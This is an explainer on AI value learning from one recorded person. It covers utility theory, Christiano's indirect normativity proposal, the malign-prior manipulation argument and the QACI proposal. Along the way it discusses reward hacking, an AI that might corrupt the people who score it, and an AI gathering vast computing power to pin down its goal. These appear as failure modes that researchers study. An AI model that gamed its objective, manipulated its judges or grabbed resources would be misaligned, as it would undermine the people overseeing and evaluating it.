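# Learning an AI's values from a recording of one person

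## What it means to read an AI's goals off a recording of one person

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a machine could learn what to pursue from evidence about people, so that no programmer has to write the goal by hand. One family of proposals takes its evidence from a single person, the **subject**. Researchers put the subject in a **controlled setting**, such as a sealed room with a computer terminal, a laboratory task or a virtual world, where instruments can make a **recording** of everything that reaches the subject and everything the subject does in response. An AI then gets its goal from the recording, though proponents disagree a good deal about how.

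Much of this work tries only to define a goal and leaves aside how anyone would compute it. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* calls this first task the specification problem. Some of the proposals look impractical because a scheme that would need infinite computing power still counts as an answer, provided it determines in principle what the AI should do.

### Why not write the goal down

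Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers a goal that looks harmless: find a process that eliminates cancerous cells from a human body without harming the human. Nothing in that sentence rules out stealing resources, replacing the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people as test subjects. A programmer can add a clause against each of these, but the system will go on searching for the highest score, and it may get there by a route that nobody thought to forbid. Soares also discusses a 2001 suggestion by Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and then have a machine bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The top score goes to enormous numbers of cheap animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

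Machine-learning researchers call the small-scale version of this reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent in such cases often optimises its objective exactly as specified, which exposes the gap between the specification and what the designers intended.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm an omission from a machine's goal can do. A person cares about several attributes of the world, the machine's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In one example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A recommender that maximises only revenue and engagement quality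 pushes those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the platform started with plenty of diversity and well-being, its designers can easily end up worse off than before they turned the recommender on.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine optimising a fixed goal that omits even one attribute the person cares about will eventually push the person's utility below any given level. This holds if the missing attribute can fall far enough and if the feasible states with utility at or above any given level form a closed and bounded set. They also show that a person who can revise the goal at intervals may avoid this result, at least in theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the many published cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically involved unintended but benign behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell,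 however, count clickbait, addiction and polarisation among the harms that engagement metrics have already contributed to.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose proposals recur in this subject, doubts that even a careful person could list all their preferences. He writes in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* that a utility function could probably describe his preferences, but that it likely has no simple specification, and that if it has one he does not know it. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in video. Hardly anyone could write down a formal test for a cat, so engineers train a recogniser on examples. A recording of a person is one possible source of examples for learning values.

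### What a utility function is

A **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome so that an option with a higher expected number is preferred. The expected number is the average weighted by probability, so a half chance of an outcome worth 10 and a half chance of one worth 0 comes to 5.

Not every set of preferences fits such a function. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over outcomes and lotteries fit one exactly when they meet four conditions:

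- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or likes them equally.
- **Transitivity.** A person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If the person likes B at least as much as A, then replacing A with B as a prize in a lottery, with the rest unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.

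Continuity makes it possible to measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. To measure Bangkok's utility on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, an experimenter can offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that wins Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, then adjust the probability until the person no longer cares which they get. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The scale is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would describe the person equally well, because Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

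### A room where everything is logged

Suppose the subject sits in the sealed room and the terminal offers these holidays. An invented recording might look like this:

| Time | What reached the subject | What the subject did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Offer: Bangkok, or a 50% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) | Chose Bangkok |
| 10:01 | Offer: Bangkok, or a 90% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) | Chose the ticket |
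| 10:02 | Offer: Bangkok, or a 70% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) | Chose Bangkok |
| 10:03 | Offer: Bangkok, or an 80% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) | Chose the ticket |
| 10:04 | Offer: Bangkok, or a 75% chance of Cardiff (otherwise Amsterdam) | Pressed "no preference" |

A real recording would be vastly longer and would include the lighting, the temperature, the food and every sound in the room.

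With a log like this, researchers can treat the subject as a mathematical function. The inputs are everything in the middle column up to a given moment, and the output is the next entry on the right. This function is the subject's **policy**. It gives what they would do in each situation, including situations that never came up, so the recording contains only a few of its values. In symbols, *a*ₜ = π(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), where the *x*'s are the inputs so far, *a*ₜ is the action at time *t* and π is the policy. If the subject is partly random, π gives probabilities. The memories, habits and mood that the subject brought into the room are all part of π.

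If a person is in a room where every input and response is recorded, anyone with a candidate model of that person can feed it the recorded inputs and compare its output with the recorded responses. This is much harder outside the room, where people respond to glances, smells and overheard remarks that nobody writes down. An observer who sees a strange choice there cannot tell whether it reflects the person or some input missing from the data.

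*What is ambitious value learning?* assumes that researchers can place a human in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with false memories of a whole life, and watch what happens. Nobody can do this, but the assumption sets aside practical shortages of data to focus on whether ambitious value learning would work even with unlimited data.

### Why one person

Two people could produce the same five rows, with Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, utilities do not support comparisons between people. So anyone who wants to add up the utilities of a population needs a way to convert one person's utilities to another's scale, and no number of recorded choices between options provides it.

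Using a population also raises the question of who belongs to it. Soares asks how to resolve conflicting preferences, and whether to count children, animals, future people and past people. Researchers who use a single person can define a target before answering these questions. A single person's inputs and outputs are also easier to separate, because in a crowd each person is part of everyone else's input.

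### Simplicity and inference

Infinitely many policies fit the recording, whether it has five rows or five billion. One policy takes the ticket whenever the chance of Cardiff exceeds 75%. Another does the same until 10:05 and always picks Amsterdam after that. The standard way to favour the sensible one is a **simplicity prior**, a rule that gives more initial probability to hypotheses that can be written as shorter programs. In the usual version, each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The recording rules out programs that get a row wrong, and the shortest remaining program carries the most weight, so the policy with the exception at 10:05 gets less weight because it needs extra code. Christiano relied on the same idea to pick out a whole person. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes Christiano's virtual human as the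 simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real one. Christiano (2011) warned early on, in *Hazards for formal specifications*, that if the universe has a short description, the shortest program that reproduces the log might be a simulation of the universe, which would isolate nothing about the human.

**Utility inference** means working back from behaviour to the utility function it supposedly serves. In machine learning this is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. In the invented log, the first four rows place Bangkok between 0.7 and 0.8, and the last row puts it at 0.75. But that calculation assumes that the subject understood the offers, believed the stated chances and chose what they liked best. Assumptions like these make up a **planner**, an account of how a person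 turns values into actions, including the mistakes they make. A planner for real people would have to be much messier. One participant in the forum thread *My plan for solving value loading is* objected that modelling human imperfections would take a huge amount of work, more like psychology research than decision theory.

### Three uses for the same log

**Identifying a person.** Here the recording identifies its subject, as a fingerprint would. It has to be detailed enough to distinguish the subject from every other system that might have produced it, but the subject's values need not appear in it. The AI's goal is whatever that person would state after long reflection, as in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). This use depends on **extrapolation**, which means working out what a person would want after more time, knowledge and thought.

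**Inferring a utility function.** The AI treats the recording as evidence about what the subject values, and maximises the utility function that the evidence supports. This is attractive, according to *What is ambitious value learning?*, because a machine that is better than people at pursuing what they care about could make the world better for them than they could themselves.

**Imitation** means training a system on the recording until it does what the subject would do, without trying to work out what the subject values. At best, the system performs as well as the subject.

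Identification, utility inference and imitation differ most clearly in how they handle the subject's mistakes. Suppose the subject had pressed the wrong key at 10:03. The slip does not harm identification and may even help, since it is one more distinctive fact about this person. It distorts the inferred utilities unless the planner allows for slips. An imitator learns that this person sometimes presses the wrong key, and will sometimes do so itself.

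### What is in dispute

It is a mathematical result that behaviour alone does not determine values. For example, a different subject could have a utility of 0.6 for Bangkok and treat every stated chance as a fifth smaller than it is. At 75%, this person would perceive a 60% chance and have no preference, and the other four rows would also be the same. The dispute is over **identifiability**, meaning whether the data plus some defensible extra assumptions would leave only one possible answer.

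People may not act in an artificial setting as they would in life. A subject at a terminal may suspect that the scenario isn't real. Richer simulations raise a different problem, because they may change the person being studied. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* pointed out that someone given a different set of life experiences ends up a different person with different values, so it is unclear whose utility function the researchers would be measuring.

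A person may not have a complete utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. If a terminal requires a choice, the subject will press a key, and the log will look the same whether they had a preference or made one up on the spot.

Soares warns that control of a superintelligent system by a small group would be a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions, and taking the system's goals from one person makes that group as small as possible. Someone who uses the recording only to identify a person, and then asks that person to state a goal, can reply that the subject is free to choose one that gives weight to everybody, but whether the subject would do so depends on who they are.

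## Using the recording to define a person who then states the goal

Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for describing a process that arrives at a goal and telling an AI to pursue that goal. In April 2012 Paul Christiano published a version precise enough to argue about, in which the process is one recorded person thinking for a very long time. As far as he knew, it was the first precise goal anyone had written down that an AI could pursue without caveats or restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences, a standard he called the "not terrible" bar. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

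### From a log to a goal

The definition has five steps.

1. Researchers isolate the subject and record every input and output for a while.
2. They define the subject as the simplest model that fits the recording. Nobody has to find this model, because the description already singles it out.
3. They describe, in mathematical terms, an imaginary environment that is good for thinking. The model has vast computing power there, can make copies of itself and has all the time it could want.
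4. They define U as the utility function that the model would output after deliberating in that environment.
5. They build an AI that maximises U.

The subject's inputs came from a terminal in the sealed room, but in the definition the model's inputs come from the imaginary environment, and its outputs control what happens there. The model might spend a simulated year learning to program, then start a thousand copies of itself to work on ethics and check one another's arguments.

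The definition does not require anyone to run steps 3 and 4. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which can be defined in one line but is very hard to compute exactly. The AI would have to act on its best estimate of U.

The output could be a single number instead of a function. The model would use its computing power to work out what the AI did and how the world turned out, then report a score. An AI that wants a high score has reason to prefer a lenient judge, so the designers would give the model no input from the AI. The model could still choose to study the AI later, once it knew how to do so safely.

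### How many replies it takes to find the right model

Step 2 relies on the simplicity prior, which halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit of program length. Updating on the evidence then multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to each reply the subject made.

Take a true model of the subject and a rival that is 10 bits shorter. The rival starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. Suppose it has no idea what the subject will say and gives each recorded reply a probability of 0.5, while the true model gives each one 0.9. Every reply then improves the true model's position by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so after *n* replies

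weight of true model ÷ weight of rival = 1.8ⁿ ÷ 1,024.

| Replies recorded | True model's weight relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 124 |
| 30 | about 44,000 |

The true model overtakes the rival at the twelfth reply, but this estimate slightly favors the true model because it leaves out replies that go against its prediction. If the questions are yes-or-no and the true model is right to be 90% confident, one reply in ten will go the other way, and the true model will have assigned that reply a probability of only 0.1, compared with the rival's 0.5. Counting these replies lowers the average gain from about 0.85 bits per reply to 0.53, so the true model overtakes the rival after about 19 replies. A much bigger head start only takes longer to overcome. At 0.85 bits per reply, the true model overtakes a rival that is a million bits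 shorter after about 1.2 million replies.

But no amount of recording can distinguish between two models that agree about everything in it. Suppose models A and B give the same probability to every recorded reply and differ only in what they predict the subject would do after forty years with a planet-sized computer. The replies then leave their relative weight unchanged. If B is 10 bits longer than A, it has 1/1,024 of A's weight however long the recording runs, and if B is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times A's weight. Another ten years of recording would rule out models that predict those years badly, but it wouldn't change the relative weight of A and B.

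This matters a great deal because the definition uses the model only in situations that nobody can record, so the simplicity prior has to determine what the subject does in them. Relying on the prior is usually reasonable. A program that simulates the subject's neurons correctly will still do so in year forty, and odd behaviour in year forty usually requires extra code, as the exception at 10:05 did in the holiday log. The most worrying objection to the proposal concerns programs that behave oddly without extra code.

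### What the recording does not need to contain

Because the log has only to identify the subject, who works out the values later, it could show nothing but card games and complaints about the food. Telling one human being from eight billion takes only about 33 bits of information, and a few minutes of video contain far more than that. (The serious competitors are strange programs and not other people, so the real requirement is higher.)

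The designers therefore don't need a planner. A good model of the subject will share the subject's failings, such as impatience, poor judgement of probability and a tendency to press the wrong key, but it will have centuries to notice them and work around them. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy instead wants to infer the utility function directly from the recorded person, which requires separating the failings from the values first.

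The designers also don't have to settle ethics. They can leave that to the simulated subject, who has more time than people who expect dangerous AI soon. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes this as kicking the can down the road, since philosophers disagree about the methods of ethics as well as the conclusions. That description is fair, but whether it counts against the proposal depends on whether the subject is better placed than the designers to solve the problem. Someone with centuries, copies of themselves and no deadline plausibly is.

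In the forum thread *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argues that a mind's delicacy makes it easier to specify, because if a slightly wrong model makes bad predictions, observations will quickly rule it out. This answers the possible objection that a mind is too delicate to specify in this way because a slightly wrong brain simulation would produce gibberish. He compares the brain to a computer, which would be ruined by flipping random bits. That fragility has little effect on people's predictions of what the computer will do unless they expect bits to flip.

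His answer works for errors that show up in the recorded situations. It does nothing about models A and B.

### Small errors over centuries

Suppose the model has a 0.9999 chance each simulated day of doing what the real subject would have done, and that its errors are never corrected. The chance that it makes no errors in 300 simulated years is about 1 in 57,000.

A departure from what the subject would have done is not necessarily a failure. A real person given the same 300 years twice would presumably not think the same thoughts in the same order both times. The proposal needs the deliberation to reach a sensible conclusion, and a sensible deliberator catches many mistakes, including its own.

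The dispute is then over whether different deliberations converge. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes a deliberator moving through the space of possible utility functions towards better ones. The deliberator may stop at a local optimum, or the best function may be one that any deliberator would eventually recognise and move towards. The post treats this convergence as a real possibility but too uncertain to bet the future of sentient life on. If the deliberator settles on a function that is only nearly right, an AI that maximises it could produce a very different world from the one the right function would favour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes shows how bad the outcome can be.

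Christiano also replies to this in *What is paul-boxing?*, where he says that nobody should specify values through language or a definition of a human mind. Such weak descriptions should only point to values indirectly, with an edict like "do whatever it is that people want". Following that edict would mean asking people when the time comes. A simulated subject could output an instruction of this kind without producing a correct theory of value. It would only need to realise that it should defer to people, a conclusion many people reach within a few hours.

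The same critical post also argues that the designers would smuggle in their own values. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so perhaps a good model leaves hunger out. But the capacity to suffer is part of what makes people care about each other, so perhaps hunger should stay in. In Christiano's version the designers do not assemble the model piece by piece, and it includes hunger if the recording shows any. They still face the choice at step 3, though, when they decide whether the imaginary environment provides food. They also have to decide how long the deliberation lasts, and the post points out that people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years but have no intuitions about how long that should take. The designers could let the model decide when to stop, but they would still be choosing its starting conditions.

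### Manipulation through the simplicity prior

The purest form of the simplicity prior, called the Solomonoff prior or universal prior, covers every possible program. Some short programs simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. It takes few bits to write down and can produce rich behaviour. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many such programs will contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will have the motive and the means to influence what the prior predicts.

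Intelligent beings that evolve inside one of these simple universes might attack the recorded subject. They would work out that people elsewhere use a simplicity prior to make important decisions, and guess what data those people will feed into it. They would then write a copy of that data at a conspicuous spot in their own universe, followed by a continuation that serves their interests. The program "run this universe and read off what appears at that spot" would then fit the recording perfectly. It would also be short, because the beings reconstruct the recording themselves and their reasoning adds nothing to the program's length.

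An honest program, on the other hand, needs bits to specify the room, the planet and the time. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* attributes the attackers' advantage to what it calls the anthropic update. The attackers can reason from the fact that somebody is feeding this string into a predictor with this prior, which narrows down the candidates considerably. Ordinary Solomonoff induction cannot make that inference. If the attackers save 10 bits this way, they get the 1,024-fold head start from the earlier example, and they keep it because they match the true model on every recorded reply.

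The proposal is unusually vulnerable to this attack. Someone who uses a simplicity prior to forecast the weather will see tomorrow's weather, and programs that predicted it wrongly will lose weight. A commenter on the same post noted that sensible attackers would make their program diverge from the truth only after a long delay, so that a long period of passive observation gives no protection. In Christiano's proposal, the program can diverge from the first second of the subject's deliberation, because that deliberation is imaginary and will never be observed. The definition also picks the single simplest model, so an attacker's model that is one bit simpler than the accurate one fully determines what the subject does. In a weighted mixture of the two, it would have only two thirds of the weight.

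Christiano anticipated part of this problem in December 2011, four months before he published the proposal. He warned that if the people who define the subject are themselves living in a simulation, whoever runs it may be able to predict their experiment, alter their surroundings and rig the result without their noticing. He thought more specific models of computation might remove some of these hazards, but he saw no ready general solution.

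The obvious repair is to build a predictor that makes the anthropic update itself, by predicting what usually happens next to physical predictors that have received this data. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that attackers could then build enormous numbers of such predictors, feed them the same data and follow it with a message of their choice. Most predictors that had received the data would then be the attackers' own. Excluding simulations would not help much, since a sufficiently rich civilisation could use real planets with real people in sealed rooms, and interfere with what those people say.

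Perhaps the predictor could give more weight to planets whose inhabitants will influence more of the universe, but it would need to know which parts of the universe matter before it had learned anything about it. Both the post's writer and Christiano were pessimistic about getting this right. Another option is to penalise slow programs, since simulating a universe takes a long time. The writer expects the attack to survive such a penalty, because a program can reason about aliens in the abstract without simulating them. One commenter doubted this and asked how the program could know what the aliens would output without simulating them. Christiano suggested that neural networks that never reuse their parameters are probably safe, because each step of computation then requires a longer description, but this would severely restrict a model of a human brain.

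It is also possible that the attack would not work at all. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside one of its programs can neither use the prior nor simulate anyone who does. They could still understand it well enough to manipulate it, but the argument for the attack depends on that gap between understanding the prior and using it. A commenter replies that such gaps are everywhere, because nearly every problem has several algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency, and the attackers only need one more efficient than the predictor's.

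Another doubt is that the prior may be reasonable. If it assigns a high probability to being inside somebody's simulation, then maybe people should too, and there is no attack to defend against. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts this view. Even if the view is right, the designers still have a problem, because they wanted a definition of one particular person, and a prior that correctly assigns a high probability to aliens controlling the recording will produce the aliens' continuation instead.

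All of this is speculation about what an uncomputable object contains, and nobody has shown an example of a malign program. But a definition is supposed to hold up without anybody checking the result, and the defenders have no argument that this one does.

Threats are a related problem. In *an argument against indirect normativity*, a forum user reported a new objection that Christiano had agreed was serious, but declined to spell it out because it involved blackmail by powerful agents. One commenter replied that blackmail endangers most advanced AI designs, not just this one. Another thought that the simulated researchers could notice anything people could notice now, and could refuse to bargain until they were ready. This commenter still worried that the AI outside the simulation might lose a bargain and abandon the definition before working out what it means.

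### The subject alone in the box

Bostrom uses the name "crypt" for putting a human in a box and modelling their inputs and outputs, and Christiano concedes that the name is not very flattering. People tend to do badly in long isolation, and a subject who goes mad is a poor source for the goal of a superintelligent machine.

The person needs to be isolated only while the recording is made, which need not take long. The designers can include sunlight, books and a good kitchen in the imaginary environment. Company is harder to provide because the recording defines only one person, but the subject can at least talk to copies. The designers could also limit each copy's life to one simulated week, then start a new copy from the end of the recording and give it the notes that earlier copies left. This would also keep the model fairly close to situations that the recording covers, because it would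 never be more than a week past the recording. However, a week may be too short to read three hundred years of notes on moral philosophy, and improving on them would take even longer.

Even a sane subject can fail at the job. The subject has to be clever enough to use the computing power and careful enough not to build something dangerous with it, so the choice of subject matters a great deal.

### A person inside the definition

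If the AI ran the model in full, the simulated subject would very likely be a person who lives for centuries, possibly in thousands of copies, to define the AI's utility function. *Nonperson Predicates* proposes a general safeguard against creating people in simulations. It is a test that returns 0 only for things that are definitely not people, though it may return 1 for any number of harmless programs. An AI that could run only models with a score of 0 could not run a faithful simulation of the subject.

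Such an AI could still reason about the subject. Most people can predict, without simulating a friend's brain, that the friend will refuse to eat a beetle. Christiano has made the general point that calibrated predictions of a human can take far less computing power than a human uses. But predicting where three centuries of philosophy will end up is much harder, and the more of the subject's reasoning the AI has to reproduce to get it right, the more its prediction may resemble a person thinking.

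An AI that cannot compute U by running the deliberation has to act on probabilities over what U might be. That may be enough for many decisions. If nearly every plausible candidate for U assigns a high value to human survival, the AI can protect people without knowing which candidate is correct. Christiano hoped that an AI about as smart as its designers could understand the definition's purpose much as they do, and conclude that watching people or asking them is a good way to learn about U.

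Relying on this has two problems. First, nearly every candidate for U is also easier to maximise once the AI knows which candidate is correct, so the AI has a reason to acquire enormous computing power to find out, and doing so might consume a great deal that people care about. It would hold back only if it already gave enough weight to candidates under which this is a loss. Second, if the AI uses an approximation, it needs some standard for which approximations are acceptable. For example, one method of estimating U might give heavy weight to the subject's religious convictions while another does not. The exact definition determines which method is right, but an AI that could consult it would not need an approximation.

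### What Christiano kept

*What is paul-boxing?* looks back at the 2012 post and separates two ideas in it. The colourful one is to define a person as the simplest model of their inputs and outputs. Christiano considers this idea mostly superseded, and writes, "Realistically the box part was never necessary." He thinks the other idea, which he calls explicit extrapolation, is probably more important. It means finding out what someone would want by looking at what they would do in a particular favourable environment.

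By early 2015 he had also proposed an AI without this kind of goal. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his description of an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh's deliberation is still hypothetical, but it is only about Arthur's next action.

In a later restatement of the 2012 proposal, Christiano replaces the imaginary person with real people deliberating in the real world. They would take as long as they liked, review everything the AI had seen and done, and score it between −1 and 1, with 0 for a world where nothing morally relevant happens. The AI's best strategy would be to keep them safe and listen to them. Christiano expects this to be safer and easier to implement than a formal definition of a hypothetical process. He also wants to avoid defining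 values by what people would have said in a counterfactual, because he thinks that would bring back many of the original problems.

Without the hypothetical, an AI that wants a high score could try to corrupt the judges, because it can reach living people but could not reach the 2012 subject. Christiano's tentative answer uses the modest preferences that people have about the next hour, such as not getting hurt. After each short period, the person says how much of their value, from 0% to 100%, they lost by turning into the person they became. The AI's utility is the final score, now on a scale from 0% to 100%, multiplied by the fraction that survived each period. If the person loses a millionth of their value each hour, about 92% remains after ten years. If the AI kills the person and installs an obedient replacement, that hour's factor is zero, so the whole product is zero whatever score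 the replacement gives. (If the hours were added instead, the AI could make up for the loss later.) Christiano sees many problems with this way of combining the numbers but considers the direction promising.

Other work has gone the opposite way, keeping the hypothetical person and cutting the recording down to one question and its answer.

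## Locating the person by one recorded question and answer

Tamsin Leake's version of this idea is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. The question is a large file of random data that a computer generates and shows to a user, the subject in this proposal. The user later stores a second file, the answer. An AI then takes as its goal whatever the answer would have been if the question had been a readable request for a goal. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a non-profit of that name with QACI as its "foremost agenda" and expected significant progress within months to years. Leake and Julia Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*. Leake also explained the reasons for each part in a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*.

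Christiano's definition identifies a model of one person and moves it to an imaginary environment, whereas QACI leaves the person at their desk and changes one file on their computer. Everything else stays the same, including the kitchen, the colleagues and the internet connection.

### One question, worked through

Suppose a computer fills a file with noise at nine on Monday morning, and a user called Ana opens it. She sees gibberish, so there is nothing to answer. Later her colleagues launch the AI. Its goal is defined by a hypothetical version of that Monday, in which the file instead contains "return a good scoring of actions", followed by enough zeros to fill the file. In that version, Ana reads the sentence, thinks for a week and stores a formula that gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. Nobody wrote this formula in the real world, so the AI has to guess what it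 would have been and choose the action with the highest score.

Random noise practically never spells out a sentence, so if Ana finds one where the noise should be, she knows she is in the hypothetical. One character in Leake's dialogue worries that this might drive the user crazy. Another replies that a fictional person who thinks clearly will try to improve the real world by cooperating with whoever is imagining them, and claims she could do this herself. That claim would be hard to test in advance.

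### Weighing the possible worlds

The definition starts with every world because it doesn't specify which one the AI is in. A world-state, written ω, is a complete description of a world at one moment, and Ω is the set of all world-states. A world's first state, α, also includes the rules for what happens next. Leake and Persson suggest running these worlds on a quantum Turing machine, an idealised quantum computer with a tape of ones and zeros. A starting tape that contains the binary number *N* has a weight proportional to 1/(*N* + 1)². A world that needs a long description therefore starts with very little weight.

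Running a world forward from ω gives a distribution over later states, Future(ω). The weight falls off roughly as 1/(*n* + 1)², where *n* is the number of steps, so a state a thousand steps away has about a millionth of the weight. If each step halved the weight, it would have only about 10⁻³⁰¹. Human beings appear very late in any computation that starts with the Big Bang, so halving would leave them with almost no weight.

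### Finding a file among particles

A world-state describes something like elementary particles, with no labels to show which ones belong to Ana's file. To find the file, the definition searches over every pair of programs *f* and *g*. Program *f* splits a world-state into the file *b* and everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ (tau). Program *g* builds a world-state from τ and any file of the same length as *b*.

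In a toy example, the world-state is the eight bits 10110100 and the file is the three bits 101. One suitable *f* splits the state into the first three bits, which are the file, and the other five, 10100, which are τ. To replace the file with 010, *g* puts 010 in front of τ, producing 01010100. Applying *f* to this new state must return 010 and the same τ. *f* and *g* must pass this test for all eight possible files.

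A pair that passes defines a location, γ (gamma), where γ(*b*′) is the world-state with *b*′ in place of the real file. Many pairs will pass, so each gets a weight:

simplicity of *f* and *g* × δ(ω) × average over *b*′ of [shared past of ω and γ(*b*′) ÷ run time of *f* and *g*].

- **Simplicity** works much as in the simplicity prior, except that *f* and *g* pay only once for code they share. In the formula Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of length quarters a program's weight.
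- **δ** (delta) is the distribution to search, such as the future of some earlier event. For each pair of programs, only the matching states with the highest δ count, and these should be the earliest.
- **Shared past** adds up, over all earlier states, how strongly each one leads to both the real world-state and the altered one. If *g* changed the file and also rewrote the history of Rome, the two would share little of their past.
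- **Run time** counts against slow programs.

A string ξ (xi) holds information that several searches can share, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory from the arrangement of its particles. Each search then needs only a date and a range of memory.

The file has to be large because *f* could build a small one from unrelated bits instead of finding the real one. In the toy world, *f* could read three unrelated bits, 001, and flip the first to get 101. If *g* flips it back, the pair passes every test. But a program that does this has to store the difference between the file and the unrelated bits, which is about as long as the file itself. Ana's file is longer than 2³¹ bits, or about 270 megabytes, so such a program would have almost no weight.

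Two more files, μ₁ and μ₂ (mu), help identify the right world. Engineers would make μ₁ before the question, and μ₂ after it but before they launch the AI. Each might contain much of the internet, a language model, the AI's code and a full explanation of QACI. The definition looks for the question in the future of μ₁. It also requires μ₂ to be more in the question's future than the question is in μ₂'s future. Leake describes this comparison as a bit hacky.

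### Reading off the answer

If *q*′ is the readable request, the altered world-state is γ(*q*′), and the definition uses the same method to search Future(γ(*q*′)) for an answer *r*. But nobody knows *r* in advance, so without further constraints the search would favour whatever is easiest to find, perhaps a run of zeros.

Leake and Persson solve this with a cryptographic signature, a choice that puzzled one commenter, who could see no purpose for it. Ana runs an expensive program *H* on her answer and the question together, and puts the result in front of the answer:

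signed answer = *H*(*r*, *q*′) followed by *r*.

The signature takes up 2³¹ bits, and a stray run of zeros will not have a valid signature. Ana must be able to compute *H*, but the AI and the search programs must not be able to, since otherwise they could forge signatures. Leake and Persson suggest that computing *H* might need a quantum computer and that the AI could run on an ordinary one.

This protection is weaker than the name suggests, because *H* uses no secret key. Anyone in Ana's world who can run *H* can sign an answer to her question. The signature shows that somebody did a computationally intensive calculation with *r* and *q*′, and the definition relies on timing to identify that person as Ana.

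The weight of *r* is the total weight of all the locations where the search finds its signed version. If *r* isn't a valid mathematical formula, it is ignored. A valid formula may refer to *q*, μ₁, μ₂, α, γ and ξ, and must produce a scoring function *u* that gives every action a number from 0 to 1.

The AI's goal combines these scoring functions over all the worlds and locations, most simply as a weighted average. The definition first rescales the weights of the answers from each question location so that they add up to 1. Suppose two question locations are equally likely, but the answers have a total weight of 0.01 at one and 0.0001 at the other, where Ana did something more elaborate. Without rescaling, the Ana who did something simpler would have a hundred times as much influence.

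The AI returns one action and halts. The action could be a Linux command, and Leake expects the action to build and launch a better AI.

### Working for longer than a week

Leake suggests intervals of about a week, which is too short to settle what an AI should do with the world. Ana can get more time because her answer is a formula that can refer to another interval. She might write "use whatever the answer would be if the question were the following notes". In that interval it is Monday again, and Ana remembers nothing of the previous attempt, but she finds the notes in her file and can improve them.

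Because nobody has to run the definition, Ana can also request calculations of any size and have the results inserted into the next question.

Twenty years of work would take about 1,040 intervals. If each had a 1% chance of failing, perhaps because a truck hit Ana partway through, a single chain would have only about a 1 in 35,000 chance of reaching the end. Leake proposes that Ana call several intervals at each stage and read all their results in each interval of the next stage. With three intervals at each stage and independent failures, the chance that some stage loses all three is about 0.1%. Errors in finding the question could also build up along a chain, so the definition passes γ from one interval to the next instead of searching for the question again.

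But every copy lives through the same week in the same world. If another laboratory launches a dangerous AI on the Wednesday, this will probably happen in most of the intervals, and that AI may well find out how to sign an answer before Ana does. Extra copies don't help with this, and Leake lists it among the problems still to solve.

### The case for a small recording

As in Christiano's proposal, the recording only has to identify the subject, so it doesn't matter that Ana's file is noise and contains nothing about her values. The AI uses the file to identify which person in which world the goal depends on, and can then learn about her from any other evidence, including people's answers to its questions. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, used both the real question and the real answer to find her. The later version doesn't use the real answer at all.

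A coincidental match is very unlikely, because 266 random bits would be enough to number every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰), and Ana's file has billions. A file is also easier to specify exactly than a person. Leake took several ideas from PreDCA, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal in which the AI looks for the agent that launched it. But Leake worried that a search for agents might pick out a nearby fly or the process of evolution instead.

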